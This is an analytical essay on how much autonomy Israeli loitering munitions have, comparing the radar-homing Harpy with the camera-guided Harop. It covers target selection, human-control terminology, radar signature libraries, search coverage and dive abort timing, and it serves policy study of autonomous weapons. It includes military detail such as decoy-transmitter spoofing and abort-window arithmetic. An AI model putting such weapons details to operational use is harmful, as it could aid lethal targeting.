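# Degrees of autonomy in Israeli loitering munitions, from the fire-and-forget Harpy to the operator-guided Harop

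## What a loitering munition is and where a human can decide

A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead. It can circle over an area, find a target and crash into it, which is why newspapers often call it a suicide drone or kamikaze drone. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), Israel's state-owned aircraft and missile maker, sells three related models. Harpy homes in on the transmissions of air-defence radars and needs no operator after launch. With Harop, an operator picks the target using pictures from the aircraft's day and thermal camera. Mini Harpy combines radar homing with camera guidance by an operator, according to Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*.

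All three finish with the same dive. They differ in who chose the object at the bottom of it, and when.

### Neither missile nor drone

The crew of a guided missile has normally found its target before it fires. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) uses the example of the first guided munition, the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War. It ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine captains fired it at ships they had already found. Many modern missiles also lock on only after launch, but the seeker (the sensor and processing in the nose) has a narrow view for a short time, so the chosen target should be the only one in sight.

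*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), distinguishes loitering munitions from missiles because they are sent to an area rather than a specific target. They can also fly for much longer. In Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton compares two weapons built to destroy the same air-defence sites. The American HARM missile travels about 55 miles and hits about 4.5 minutes after launch, while Harpy can search for two and a half hours and cover more than 300 miles. IAI now advertises nine hours for Harpy, as Bode and Watts note in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023).

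The crew's knowledge at launch matters more than the shape of the aircraft. In the early 1980s the US Navy fielded a version of the Tomahawk missile to sink Soviet ships beyond the horizon. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) explains that the crew fired the missile along a bearing to an estimated range. If the missile found nothing there, it began a radar search of the water that the target ship could have reached in the meantime. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the weapon would have been an ordinary homing missile if the Navy had had a good way to locate the ships.

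A loitering munition is itself a missile. Some larger models may be able to return if they find nothing to hit, though most destroy themselves. A reusable armed drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper can also circle for hours, but it fires the missiles it carries and flies home. Prices reflect this difference. Bode and Watts put the small American Switchblade 300 at roughly $50,000 and some versions of the Reaper at $32 million.

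Specialists have not always agreed on whether the term "loitering munition" covers weapons with a human operator. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz reserved it for weapons that search for a class of targets and select one themselves, and they found only one operational example, Harpy. Their definition excludes the operator-guided Harop. In 2017, SIPRI described most loitering weapons as remotely operated, and Bode and Watts use the term in the same wider sense. The wider definition is useful because it leaves open who chooses the target.

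### Radars that switch off

Surface-to-air missiles brought down more than 200 American aircraft over Vietnam. The batteries that fire them depend on radar, and a radar reveals its position whenever it transmits, so air forces built anti-radiation missiles that home in on the signal. Defenders responded by putting their batteries on vehicles and transmitting only now and then. A missile that can fly for four minutes is of little use against a radar that has stopped transmitting.

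Israel got round this over Lebanon in 1982 by using decoy aircraft to lure missile crews into switching on their radars, then striking with anti-radiation missiles. SIPRI traces Harpy to that experience. A munition that can circle for hours can wait for a radar to transmit. The radar crew can stay silent, which leaves its missiles without radar guidance, or transmit and draw an attack. Either outcome serves the suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD), the task for which IAI built Harpy.

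Aviram (2025), in *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, credits the United States and Germany with the early work on these weapons and calls Harpy the first operational system of its kind. Cost and technical problems helped end the American, British and German projects. According to SIPRI, unease about leaving targeting to a machine also contributed, as the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times.

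### The steps of an attack

Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, describes an attack as a "detect-to-engage" sequence, a series of actions that ends with a strike. Each action can be examined separately. The data link in the table below is the radio connection that carries pictures and status information to the operator and commands to the weapon.

| Step | When a person does it | When the machine does it |
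|---|---|---|
| Setting the area and target class | A commander marks out where the weapon may attack and what kind of object | Software only applies the limits that people loaded before launch |
| Flight | An operator steers or redirects the aircraft over the data link | An autopilot follows coordinates that people entered |
| Search | An operator points the camera | The seeker scans the area on a set pattern |
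| Detection | An operator notices something in the picture | Software picks a signal or shape out of the background |
| Identification | An operator judges what the object is | Software compares it with stored signatures |
| Target selection | An operator picks this particular object for attack | Software takes the match that ranks highest under preset rules |
| Attack | An operator guides the dive | A tracker or homing seeker guides the dive |
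| Abort | An operator breaks off the attack over the data link | The weapon breaks off when the target's signal disappears |

Even with Harpy, people take the first step: before launch, they decide to destroy enemy radars within a certain area and load the list of radar signatures that the seeker will compare with the signals it receives. Machines commonly handle the flight and the final dive, even in weapons with an operator. In IAI's own account of Harop, which Bode and Watts quote, the munition flies by itself to a holding area, the operator chooses a target in the video image, and the munition then tracks that target and dives on it.

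The weapons differ most in the middle steps. In a radar hunter, these steps are nearly one, because the weapon detects and identifies a transmission that matches its stored list at the same moment, and ranking rules determine which target it attacks. SIPRI reports that if the weapon cannot find a target of the preferred type, it is supposed to move on to a secondary one. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz describes a camera version that flies to an area, turns on its seeker and runs an image classifier on one object after another until something registers as a Russian tank, which it then destroys.

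When an operator is present, the same steps can be divided between the operator and the software. Automatic target recognition (ATR), software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes, may only put a marker on a screen. SIPRI counted 154 military systems with some autonomy in targeting. In 50 of them the software only advised a human operator, and 49 could engage a target without an operator's direct involvement. For another 31, SIPRI could not determine which of these was true. Nearly all the rest carried no weapons. A weapon can therefore be accurately described as having "autonomous targeting" whether its software can engage targets or only advise an operator.

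It is important to distinguish identification from target selection. Identification establishes that an object is a radar of a certain type, while target selection is the decision to destroy that particular radar at that place. An officer who approved "enemy radars in this valley" before launch has chosen the class of target, but may never learn which radar the munition hit.

"Abort" can also mean two different things. When a radar goes silent, Harpy can break off its attack and return to circling without any human involvement. It responds only to the lost signal, so if civilians walked up to a radar that was still transmitting, the dive would continue. An operator with a camera could see them and call off the attack. According to SIPRI, an operator can abort until a few seconds before impact and then send the munition back to circling, order it to self-destruct or, with some models, bring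 it home.

### One word for flying and for choosing

IAI's *MSL HAROP Brochure* (2025) puts the phrase "Autonomous platform operation" directly above "Man-in-the-loop attack". "Autonomous" here means that the aircraft can fly without a pilot controlling it, but a strike still needs a person. A reader who saw only the first phrase could easily think that Harop finds and attacks targets by itself.

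Other makers use "autonomous" just as loosely. In a 2020 interview, Steve Gitlin, then marketing chief of the American firm AeroVironment, used it to describe an onboard computer that keeps the aircraft on a target the user has already locked onto. This is normal usage in missile engineering, where, SIPRI warns, the word means only that the missile finds its pre-assigned target without help. SIPRI also doubts that flight along preset coordinates, the usual method, should be called autonomous.

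Scharre and Horowitz conclude that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without specifying the task. Their example is the self-driving car, whose passenger still picks the destination. Similarly, a loitering munition with only flight autonomy flies itself, but a human picks the target. With targeting autonomy, the munition also selects the target, from a list of permitted kinds.

### In, on and out of the loop

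Three terms are usually used to describe human control. A human is in the loop when a person must approve each attack (manufacturers write "man in the loop", or MITL). A human is on the loop when the weapon attacks unless a supervising person stops it. A human is out of the loop when the weapon selects and attacks a target and nobody can intervene. Scharre and Horowitz tie all three terms to the selection and engagement of specific targets, so the terms don't depend on who flies the aircraft.

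If the operator does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop will not attack, but one with a human on the loop will.

The power to stop an attack and the duty to approve it are different safeguards, and a weapon can have one without the other, but published descriptions are often careless about the distinction. Bode and Watts, in a table adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, class a person's approval of a machine-proposed target as "on the loop", yet their summary describes weapons that manufacturers call "human-in-the-loop" in almost the same terms. SIPRI says that in the human-in-the-loop mode of several Israeli munitions, an operator supervises and can abort, which sounds more like "on the loop" by the definitions SIPRI itself reprints. IAI's brochure describes Harop as "supervised by remote human-in-the-loop mission control".

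Supervision also needs a working connection. Aviram treats the data link as mandatory for camera-guided munitions and optional for the rest, and gives about 200 kilometres as the typical limit for contact with a ground station. Beyond that distance, the human is out of the loop for a radar-hunting munition, even if the control station has controls for intervening. Jamming could have the same effect at shorter range, unless the weapon is programmed to break off when it loses contact.

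Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would drop the loop language because "in the loop" suggests a constant watch over each weapon that even ordinary missiles do not get, while a human commander always authorises the use of force. Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on weapons which, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention. The argument seems right about responsibility, but it is less help in working out what the machine did, because "human judgement" covers both the officer who launches Harpy against a class of target in a chosen area and the pilot who fires a homing missile at a particular aircraft.

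### What "fire-and-forget" leaves out

A weapon is called fire-and-forget if it needs no further human input after launch, whether or not a person chose its target beforehand.

A person has usually chosen the target before the weapon is launched. A pilot who fires a radar-guided air-to-air missile generally cannot call it back, but has already picked the enemy aircraft or group of aircraft. Lipton (2023), in the *New York Times*, quotes Paul Scharre's comparison with a police dog sent after a suspect. The American CBU-105 bomb is a less clear case. A person chooses only the group of vehicles to attack, and the bomb releases 40 submunitions over it, each of which can find and attack an armoured vehicle by itself.

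Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile can go a step further and find an armoured vehicle on its own, given a search area and a target type. SIPRI still likens it to a fire-and-forget missile. The term also fits Harpy, although no one has picked out the radar it will hit.

Work offers a better test, based on the order of events. The choice was human if a person chose the target or target group before activating the weapon, and the machine's if the weapon selected a target after a person activated it. The test needs some care with Harop, because the operator launches it before choosing a target through its camera.

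Four questions therefore do more work than any of the labels, and they apply to every weapon of this kind.

1. Who picks the individual target? Choosing an area and a class of object does not count as picking one.
2. What information does that person or machine have? An anti-radiation seeker has a radio signal and its direction. An operator has a camera picture, perhaps a poor one. Human choice is no guarantee of a good view, either: Scharre and Horowitz point out that a pilot firing beyond visual range has no image of the target, only what a computer reports from radar.
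3. When does the choice happen? It may come before launch, hours before impact, or in the last minute over the target. The longer the gap, the more the scene on the ground can change.
4. Who can still stop the attack? An operator can, given a data link and a few seconds to spare. Against a radar-homing munition the crew of the target sometimes can too, by switching off.

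## Harpy: attacking radars without an operator

IAI first tested Harpy in 1989. The idea came from the 1982 attack on Syrian air defences in Lebanon, which had required decoy drones, a command post and fighters with costly missiles. According to The War Zone's *Meet Israel’s ‘Suicide Squad’ of Self-Sacrificing Drones*, Israeli manufacturers wanted a single drone that could do the whole job. They began by modifying existing drones, and Harpy was in service by the early 1990s.

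Accounts of Harpy's origins conflict. In one version, the South African firm Kentron sold IAI the designs of its ARD-10 drone in the late 1980s, and IAI built Harpy from them. METIS's *Harpy*, an entry in a subscription database of munitions, traces the weapon to a German anti-radar drone by Dornier. Israel maintains that Harpy is an Israeli design.

*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users of the Harpy, and Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* (2016) adds Chile. The sale to China in 1994 was worth about $55 million. In 2004 China sent its Harpys back to Israel for an upgrade, and the United States objected that they could threaten Taiwanese and American forces. Israel returned them in 2005 without the upgrade.

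### From the truck to the target

Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* describes a battery of three trucks with a ground control station. Each truck carries 18 munitions in sealed canisters that also serve as launchers, so one battery can launch 54. The crew plans the mission in the control station and programs each munition separately. Shortly before launch, they test the seeker with a radar simulator.

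A rocket pushes the munition out of its canister. Its wings unfold and a small piston engine takes over, according to The Aviationist's article *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), written with IAI's help. Harpy then flies itself along a series of waypoints to its patrol area, and from here on it needs nothing from the crew.

Over the area, the anti-radiation seeker searches for radar transmissions along the flight path and to either side. When it receives one, software ranks the threat and compares the signal with the emitter library, the list of radar signatures that the crew loaded before launch. If the signal passes these checks, Harpy enters a near-vertical dive and homes in on the source.

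The Harpy dives steeply because most air-defence systems cannot detect or engage anything directly above them. Its warhead goes off just above the target, which does the most damage to the antenna and whatever is around it.

It's less clear how the ranking works when the radars do not all transmit at once. Suppose a low-priority search radar comes on in the first hour, while the high-priority radar of a missile battery stays silent. Harpy could dive immediately or wait for the better target. Either rule is defensible, since waiting may mean ending the mission without attacking any radar. Neither Defense Update nor The Aviationist explains which rule Harpy follows, or whether planners can choose.

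If the radar shuts down during the dive, Harpy can automatically break off and resume circling in search of a target. The main benefit is probably that the munition doesn't hit empty ground. But Harpy may then attack a different radar, many kilometres away, if the next matching signal comes from there.

If no target turns up at all, Harpy destroys itself over an area that the planners designated in advance.

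| Choice | Who or what makes it | When | Information behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol area and route | Mission planners | Before launch | Maps and intelligence about the air defences |
| Length of the search | Mission planners, within the limits of the fuel | Before launch | The timetable of the wider operation |
| Which radar types count as hostile | The people who compile and load the library | Before launch | Earlier recordings of radar signals |
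| Which types take priority | Mission planners | Before launch | A judgement about which radars are most dangerous |
| Where to self-destruct | Mission planners | Before launch | Maps |
| Which individual radar to attack | Harpy | In flight | A matching signal and its direction |
| When to dive | Harpy, after a radar crew has switched on | In flight | The same signal |
| Whether to break off | Harpy | During the dive | Whether the signal is still there |

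Planners can greatly narrow the range of targets Harpy can select. It has almost nothing to select between if its library holds one radar type and it is sent to a valley with one battery, but many possible targets if the library holds dozens of types and it patrols a whole front. An observer who knew only the model name could not tell which of these missions it was flying.

### What a radar signature reveals

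Radars differ in frequency, in the length and spacing of their pulses, and in the timing of the beam's sweeps past a receiver. Together, these measurements can often identify the type of radar, from which an analyst can infer its job, such as guiding a particular missile.

Harpy's library depends on someone recording radar signals beforehand. Israeli drones did similar work before the 1982 attack, collecting the frequencies of Syrian radars, which the Israelis then programmed into their anti-radiation missiles. A hostile radar may not match anything in Harpy's library if nobody has recorded it or if its crew has saved an unfamiliar mode for wartime.

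Published descriptions differ on whether Harpy attacks a radar whose signal matches nothing in its database. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, writing in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012, says that Harpy attacks any radar its database does not identify as friendly, which would make an unknown radar a target. Defense Update describes a library of hostile emitters, and The Aviationist a database of known air-defence systems, in which case Harpy would ignore an unknown radar. The second version seems more likely to be right, because The Aviationist had IAI's help and because a weapon that dived on every unfamiliar transmitter would be wasted on ships and airports.

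Even a perfect signal match gives no information about the radar's surroundings. Sharkey points out that Harpy cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school. The signal is the same in both places. ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* argues more generally that users of such weapons assume the radar belongs to an anti-aircraft installation, but detection alone does not establish that it is a legitimate target. The seeker also cannot detect a repair crew beside the antenna or a bus parked behind it.

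The signature also doesn't identify the radar's owner. Armies on opposite sides of a war sometimes operate the same imported model, and a neutral neighbour may have it too. In such cases, whether Harpy avoids friendly and neutral radars depends on where the planners send it.

An enemy can exploit Harpy's reliance on radar signals. In the Brookings article, Atherton cites a United Nations study which found that an adversary could feed a loitering munition misleading data and make it crash away from its target. For Harpy, the obvious method would be a cheap transmitter that imitates a radar in the munition's library. If the imitation is good enough, Harpy will dive on the transmitter.

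### What Harpy NG changed

IAI presented a new version, Harpy NG (for "New Generation"), at the Singapore Airshow in 2016. Its seeker detects frequencies down to 0.8 gigahertz, while the older one covered 2 to 18 gigahertz. According to Defense Update, IAI made this change because modern radars that find targets and guide missiles had been moving to lower bands, where the first Harpy could not detect them.

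The wider band also covers more civilian transmitters. Long-range air-traffic radars commonly work at around 1.3 gigahertz, which is below the old seeker's band but within the new one's. The old seeker already covered airport radars near 2.8 gigahertz and ship navigation radars near 9.4. Frequency alone was therefore never enough to identify a radar as military, and Harpy NG relies even more on the other measurements and on the library being correct.

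IAI's second change was to put the new seeker into the Harop's airframe. This gave the weapon longer range and endurance and a higher ceiling, and let customers with both weapons share training and maintenance.

Reports of Harpy NG's endurance vary. In 2016 Ynetnews gave about nine hours, which it said was 40 percent more than the previous model; that would put the older Harpy at roughly six and a half. Defense Update, covering the same air show, gave Harpy NG about six hours. IAI has since advertised nine hours. At the average speed of 120 kilometres per hour that Ynetnews reports, the munition would fly about 1,080 kilometres in that time.

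Harpy NG also has more elaborate instructions for a failed search. Ynetnews reports that the crew can load several attack scenarios, so that if the primary target is absent, the munition goes for a secondary target or crashes in a set area. Watts and Bode describe the primary target as one that the operator has designated. Neither source makes clear whether this means a particular radar whose position the crew already knows, in which case a person has chosen it, or the most wanted type of radar, in which case the weapon still chooses the individual radar. The same doubt applies to the secondary target.

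### Why the HARM comparison matters

The American HARM missile also homes in on radar transmissions, but crews normally fire it at a radar they have already detected. Scharre and Horowitz say the two weapons are used differently because a HARM stays in the air for about four and a half minutes and Harpy for hours.

A pilot who fired a HARM with no particular radar in mind would almost certainly waste it, because the missile would fall to the ground before a radar started transmitting in front of it. Its short flight therefore forces a person to find the target first. Harpy's whole purpose is to let a crew attack radars they have not yet found, which its long flight makes possible.

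Scharre and Horowitz conclude from this that Harpy's longer flying time has moved target selection from the human to the machine. Its sensor and software need not be any more advanced than those of a homing missile, and both weapons may recognise only a class of target. But the person who launches the missile has picked a specific radar, or at most a specific group of them, while the person who launches Harpy has approved a class of radars over a wide area.

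In *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, Scharre considered only two operational weapons fully autonomous, Harpy and the PMK-2, a sea mine that releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes.

Some critics argue that the line between HARM and Harpy is artificial because any weapon with a seeker "selects" a target when it locks on. Scharre and Horowitz reply that, by this definition, autonomous weapons have existed since the homing torpedoes of the Second World War and there is nothing new to discuss. Their definitions use "decision" only for what a person does or fails to do, which avoids arguing over whether a machine can decide something.

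Their reply works, but if what matters is what the person knew at launch, Harpy's classification depends on the mission as well as the model. If a crew had already located the only radar in an area and launched Harpy NG against it, their choice of target would be about as specific as with a HARM, though made longer before impact. Scharre and Horowitz accept the general point when they advise readers to examine a weapon's doctrine and procedures along with its technical specifications. The case for classifying Harpy as a machine that selects its own targets is strongest for the mission IAI advertises, in which nobody knows the radar's position beforehand.

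A HARM comes from a predictable direction at a predictable speed, and the danger passes in minutes. Harpy, however, keeps radars at risk for as long as it stays in the air, according to Defense Update.

### Nine hours over 1,260 square kilometres

Bode and Watts argue that as loitering munitions cover more ground for longer, their users become less certain where, when and against whom the weapon will use force. Human control may then become "more nominal than meaningful". They want states to limit the area and duration of such missions.

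A simple example shows what is at stake. Assume that Harpy circles a fixed point, and that its seeker can detect a radar up to 20 kilometres away in every direction. The 20 kilometres is an invented figure. In practice the reach would depend on the power of the radar, on hills in between and on whether the beam points towards the munition. On this assumption the seeker covers

π × 20² ≈ 1,260 square kilometres,

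which is equal to a square with sides of about 35 kilometres. If Harpy flew back and forth along a 50-kilometre line instead, it would cover another 2,000 square kilometres, though not all of it at the same moment.

Watts and Bode give Harpy a range of 200 kilometres. At 120 kilometres per hour, it would take an hour and 40 minutes to reach a loiter point at that distance, leaving seven hours and 20 minutes of its advertised nine-hour endurance. The warhead would therefore go off between one hour 40 minutes and nine hours after the crew's last decision, compared with at most four and a half minutes for a HARM.

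A lorry-mounted radar moving at 30 kilometres per hour could cross the circle in 80 minutes. Even if a planner knew the position of every battery at launch and had checked what stood near each one, the batteries could have moved to unchecked places by the third hour. This supports Bode and Watts, because the longer Harpy loiters, the less the planner's knowledge applies to the place it will hit.

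The size of Harpy's search area is a cruder guide for the planner than the number of matching radars inside it and what surrounds them. A circle of 1,260 square kilometres might contain a single missile battery in an empty desert, or six along a populated coast. In the desert, the planner has almost chosen the target. On the coast, Harpy will select one of six radars, and the planner cannot predict which neighbourhood the warhead will land in. Halving the radius would shrink the circle to about 314 square kilometres, but this would help little on the coast if the smaller circle still contained the town. Limiting the area is useful mostly because planners can more easily learn what a smaller area contains. Bode and Watts also recommend keeping munitions that select their own targets out of populated areas, which addresses the coastal case more directly.

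A limit on time has a clearer effect, because each launch is a new human decision. According to Ynetnews, a Harpy NG battery has three launchers with 12 munitions each. Launched one after another under the assumptions above, the 36 munitions could keep watch over the circle for 11 days. If the crew reviewed the plan before each launch, none would be acting on instructions more than nine hours old.

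Atherton compares anti-radar loitering munitions to airborne mines because someone places an explosive in an environment and it responds to whatever has the right characteristics. Both weapons wait for a target, though a Harpy stops being a danger when its flight ends, while a landmine can remain dangerous for decades. But Harpy's crew knows neither the individual target nor the exact place where the weapon will explode, while a person who lays a mine by hand knows the place.

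### Are radars a safe thing to leave to a machine?

Defenders of weapons like Harpy can reasonably reply that an air-defence radar is an unusually distinctive military object. A missile-guidance radar has few civilian counterparts, and a seeker that searches for radar pulses will not confuse it with a person. Atherton describes such attacks as military hardware destroying military hardware, and sees a far deeper problem in machines that hunt people. Scharre and Horowitz likewise say that weapons aimed at objects carry a different level of risk from weapons aimed at people. Even Bode and Watts, who want strict rules, would allow autonomous targeting of "objects that are military objectives by nature", and an air-defence radar is a very clear example.

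The Harpy identifies a radar by the signal it has to transmit in order to work. A program that searches for tanks with a camera has a harder task, because mud, camouflage and odd angles can make it mistake one kind of object for another.

The distinctiveness of radars answers the half of the area-and-time argument that concerns the type of target, but it is much less persuasive about the target's surroundings. Harpy's warhead weighs about 15 kilograms and bursts above the antenna to damage what is nearby, so whether it harms only the battery depends on where the battery is parked. The planner's judgement about the type of target remains reliable over nine hours, but the judgement about who might be standing near it can go out of date in minutes.

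Even a simple rule, such as matching a signal against a library, can have fatal results in situations its users did not foresee. Scharre cites the American Patriot air-defence system, which most people would call merely automated. In 2003 it shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing the pilots. A major factor was that people did not completely understand how the system worked. The Patriot is a different type of weapon from the Harpy, however, and it had operators present.

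### Testing IAI's description

IAI's October 2025 brochure, *HARPY*, calls the munition a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and says it "searches, identifies, acquires, attacks and destroys" enemy radars.

The list is accurate, since each verb matches a step in the mission sequence that Harpy carries out with no operator. Here "autonomous" covers target selection as well as flight, so the word is more informative than it is in IAI's Harop brochure. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, notes that people often cite Harpy as an example of a fully autonomous weapon because it can engage radars without human supervision. This does not settle whether Harpy is an autonomous weapon in law, or whether any military has used it this way in war.

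The words "fully" and "independent" describe Harpy accurately only after launch. Before launch, people choose the area, the radar types, the priorities and the place where an unused munition will destroy itself. The words also suggest more sophistication than Harpy needs. Scharre calls the underlying technology "not particularly sophisticated", and none of the published accounts describes it learning or revising its own rules. People write the instructions Harpy follows, but they do not specify exactly when or where it will apply them.

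IAI also advertises on its website that a crew can launch Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location", which is the company's clearest confirmation that nobody has to pick the individual radar. Taken literally, the phrase understates how much the weapon depends on intelligence, because someone must have recorded the radar's signal and have a reason to expect a radar in the patrol area. The US Navy lacked the second kind of knowledge with its anti-ship Tomahawk, which it withdrew in the 1990s. According to Scharre, naval officers have said that nobody really understood how to use the missile, because crews did not know where to fire it. Scharre suggests that a longer search, or a likely area such as a border, could ease the problem. Harpy can search for longer, but its planners must still identify a likely area.

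The brochure also claims "over 40 Years of field operational experience". Forty years before October 2025 was October 1985, more than three years before the first tests in 1989. Counting from those tests gives 36 years, and counting from Harpy's entry into service in the early 1990s gives about 35 at most.

The figure is at least four years too long for Harpy's time in the field, and probably describes IAI's history with loitering munitions instead. In January 2022 The Aviationist credited the company with more than 35 years of experience in such weapons, which would have grown to nearly 40 years or more by late 2025. That count starts around the mid-1980s, when IAI may already have been developing Harpy. The modified drones that Israel used after 1982 might also justify an earlier starting date, if IAI counts them as forerunners.

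## Harop: an operator chooses the target through a camera

The first Harpy could not receive orders in flight. In December 2000, Flight International reported that IAI was developing a version with a data link for receiving them and two sensors, one optical and one for detecting radar transmissions. A customer would launch a "squadron" of these munitions into an area, where they would circle like the first Harpy while a ground station or an aircraft sent them updates about possible targets.

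It is harder to tell how much a person would have decided. In the 2000 account, the ground station or aircraft sets the munitions' attack priority. This might mean only that people could revise the ranking after launch, while each munition still chose its own radar. In November 2002, Flight International described an operator who could assign a weapon to a specific emitter. That person would be selecting the target, though perhaps from only a signal and its direction. The optical sensor could have supplied a picture, but neither article explains whether the operator would see it before the dive.

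Operator control was probably also attractive because it could avoid wasting munitions. If six Harpys are circling over the same valley and one radar comes on, all six may dive on it. An operator with a data link could send one munition and keep the other five.

### The reported sale to China

According to the 2002 article, China had signed a $100 million deal for "a large number" of Harpys with the data link and both sensors. Flight International gave a different history when it covered the later dispute over upgrading China's Harpys. It cited American sources for an upgrade contract signed in 2003 and described the data link and second sensor, which China had supposedly already ordered, as features of a future Harpy.

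The $100 million deal may have been a separate purchase, or the report of it may have been an early, garbled account of the upgrade contract. Neither article is evidence that China received a Harpy that an operator could direct, and the upgrade never took place.

The United States objected to the upgrade even though Harpy contained no American-made subsystems. Shortly before, it had also opposed Israel's sale of Phalcon airborne early-warning systems to China. Israel cancelled that sale and in 2002 agreed to pay China $350 million in compensation.

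### Why a camera replaced the radar seeker

IAI began work on Harop in the late 1990s and first showed it publicly at an Indian air show in 2009, according to Bode and Watts. The two-sensor Harpy was therefore in development at the same time, and it and Harop may have been stages of one programme. In an early description, Flight International called Harop a bigger, improved Harpy whose electro-optical sensor lets the operator select targets while it circles. According to The Aviationist, IAI replaced the anti-radiation sensor with the camera and the autonomous targeting with an operator.

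Unlike Harpy's seeker, a camera can find a missile battery's launchers while the radar is off, as well as targets that have no radar. IAI now lists command posts, supply depots, tanks and uncrewed boats among Harop's targets. Moving targets are also less of a problem, because a camera tracker can follow a vehicle for as long as it stays in view.

The camera also shows what is around the target, so an operator could see that a radar stood on the roof of a school. In a press release for a naval version, IAI (2017) said the operator can engage or abort in real time in order to avoid collateral damage.

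In exchange, Harop lost much of Harpy's ability to search. A camera looking straight down from 3,000 metres with a 20-degree field of view (both figures are hypothetical) would see a circle about 1,060 metres across, with an area of less than one square kilometre. The radar seeker in the earlier example covered 1,260 square kilometres. An operator can point the camera elsewhere, but only at one place at a time, and cloud or smoke may block the view.

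A German project seems to have dealt with this by adding a second aircraft. Watts and Bode describe WABEP, which combined Harop with the KZO, a surveillance drone made by the German company Rheinmetall, presumably so that the drone could find targets for the munition. The system had been tested by the end of 2011, but Germany did not buy it. The catalogue lists Israel, Azerbaijan, India, Morocco, Turkey and an unnamed Asian country as users of Harop itself.

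### A move towards more human control

In 2014, Scharre pointed out that the change from the Harpy to the Harop was the opposite of the one people usually fear. The Harpy chose its own targets, while the newer Harop had a person in the loop for both selection and engagement. Scharre found the same pattern in LOCAAS, an American loitering munition. The United States developed it in the 1990s to search for targets by itself but never fielded it, and a later version included a human in the loop.

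Scharre attributes this to military self-interest. An operator makes a weapon less likely to hit friendly troops or civilians, or to miss and waste an expensive munition. A data link also lets commanders change the target in flight.

Two weapons are thin evidence for a trend, and Harpy NG, which came years after Harop, still needs no operator. Harop may also have an operator for a practical reason. Software of the early 2000s was poor at recognising tanks in video, so once IAI had decided on a camera, it more or less needed a person to pick out the targets. The two-sensor Harpy does support Scharre's view, because IAI was adding a data link to a weapon that could already find radars without help. At least some customers must have wanted more control for its own sake.

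### From the canister to the dive

A Harop unit consists of launchers and a mission control shelter, from which the crew programs each munition before launch. The munition launches from a canister on a truck or ship and flies by itself to what IAI calls a holding area. During this flight, the operator only checks its position and status from time to time.

The Aviationist explains that when several Harops are circling at once, the operator selects one for the search and attack and monitors the others. The operator sends the selected munition to the target area, searches the area with its camera, picks a target in the video and starts the attack. The munition then tracks the target automatically and dives on it at any angle from nearly flat to vertical. Its 15-kilogram warhead explodes on impact. The operator can then send a second Harop to look at the damage.

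The operator also decides when to attack. An operator who finds a launcher beside a road can wait for the traffic to clear, as long as the launcher stays there and the Harop has fuel.

IAI gives Harop a circular error probable of less than one metre, which means that at least half of all strikes should land within a metre of the aim point. This figure measures how accurately Harop tracks and dives at the target the operator has chosen. It does not account for operator errors such as mistaking a water tanker for a missile launcher.

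If something changes during the dive, the operator can abort, send the munition back to circling and use it against another target later in its nine-hour flight. Harop cannot land, so every one launched is lost, whether or not it hits anything. IAI fitted simple landing gear to test prototypes but left it off the production model to save weight and cost.

### Four points of control

From IAI's description of such a mission, Bode and Watts derive four points at which people can exercise control.

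1. Before launch, they choose where the munition will circle, through the launch position, the holding area or both.
2. During the flight, the operator can redirect it to a different area.
3. Before an attack, the operator inspects the target on video and judges whether force is appropriate.
4. During the attack, the operator can call it off if the situation on the ground has changed.

Harpy's crew has only the first of these. Redirecting the aircraft changes what the camera can find but does not select a target. Harop differs from Harpy mainly in the inspection before the attack, when a person both identifies and selects the target. An operator may correctly identify a rocket launcher and still decide not to attack it because it is parked outside a clinic.

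The operator can correct a mistake by aborting the attack only if the mistake becomes visible in time. Aborting, redirecting the munition and inspecting the target all require a working data link. If the link fails early in the flight, Harop's crew has no more control than Harpy's.

Bode and Watts say only that operators can do this "in principle". They could not verify whether the armies that own Harop use it as IAI describes, and a customer's own rules might require more or fewer checks than the design does.

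### How much time is there to abort?

IAI doesn't publish the length of a Harop dive, but a rough figure is easy to calculate. The Aviationist gives a top speed of 225 knots and a maximum altitude of 15,000 feet for Harpy NG, which has the same airframe. Assume that Harop dives vertically from that height at a constant 225 knots, or about 380 feet per second. The dive then takes

15,000 ÷ 380 ≈ 39.5 seconds.

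Delays reduce the time the operator has to abort an attack. Suppose the video takes half a second to arrive, the operator needs two seconds to notice a problem and react, and the abort command takes another half second to reach the munition. The operator then cannot abort in time to save a person who steps into view less than three seconds before impact.

Returning to circling takes longer than self-destruction because the munition has to pull out of its dive. If it can turn at three times the acceleration of gravity, it needs about 455 metres of height to level off, a height it would lose in about four seconds if it kept diving. The operator can therefore respond by destroying the munition until three seconds before impact, but can return it to circling for another attack only until about seven seconds before impact.

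| Height at start of dive | Length of dive | Time in which the operator can still respond to a change by self-destruction | Time in which the munition can still return to circling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 feet | 39.5 seconds | First 36.5 seconds | First 32.6 seconds |
| 5,000 feet | 13.2 seconds | First 10.2 seconds | First 6.2 seconds |
| 3,000 feet | 7.9 seconds | First 4.9 seconds | First 1 second |

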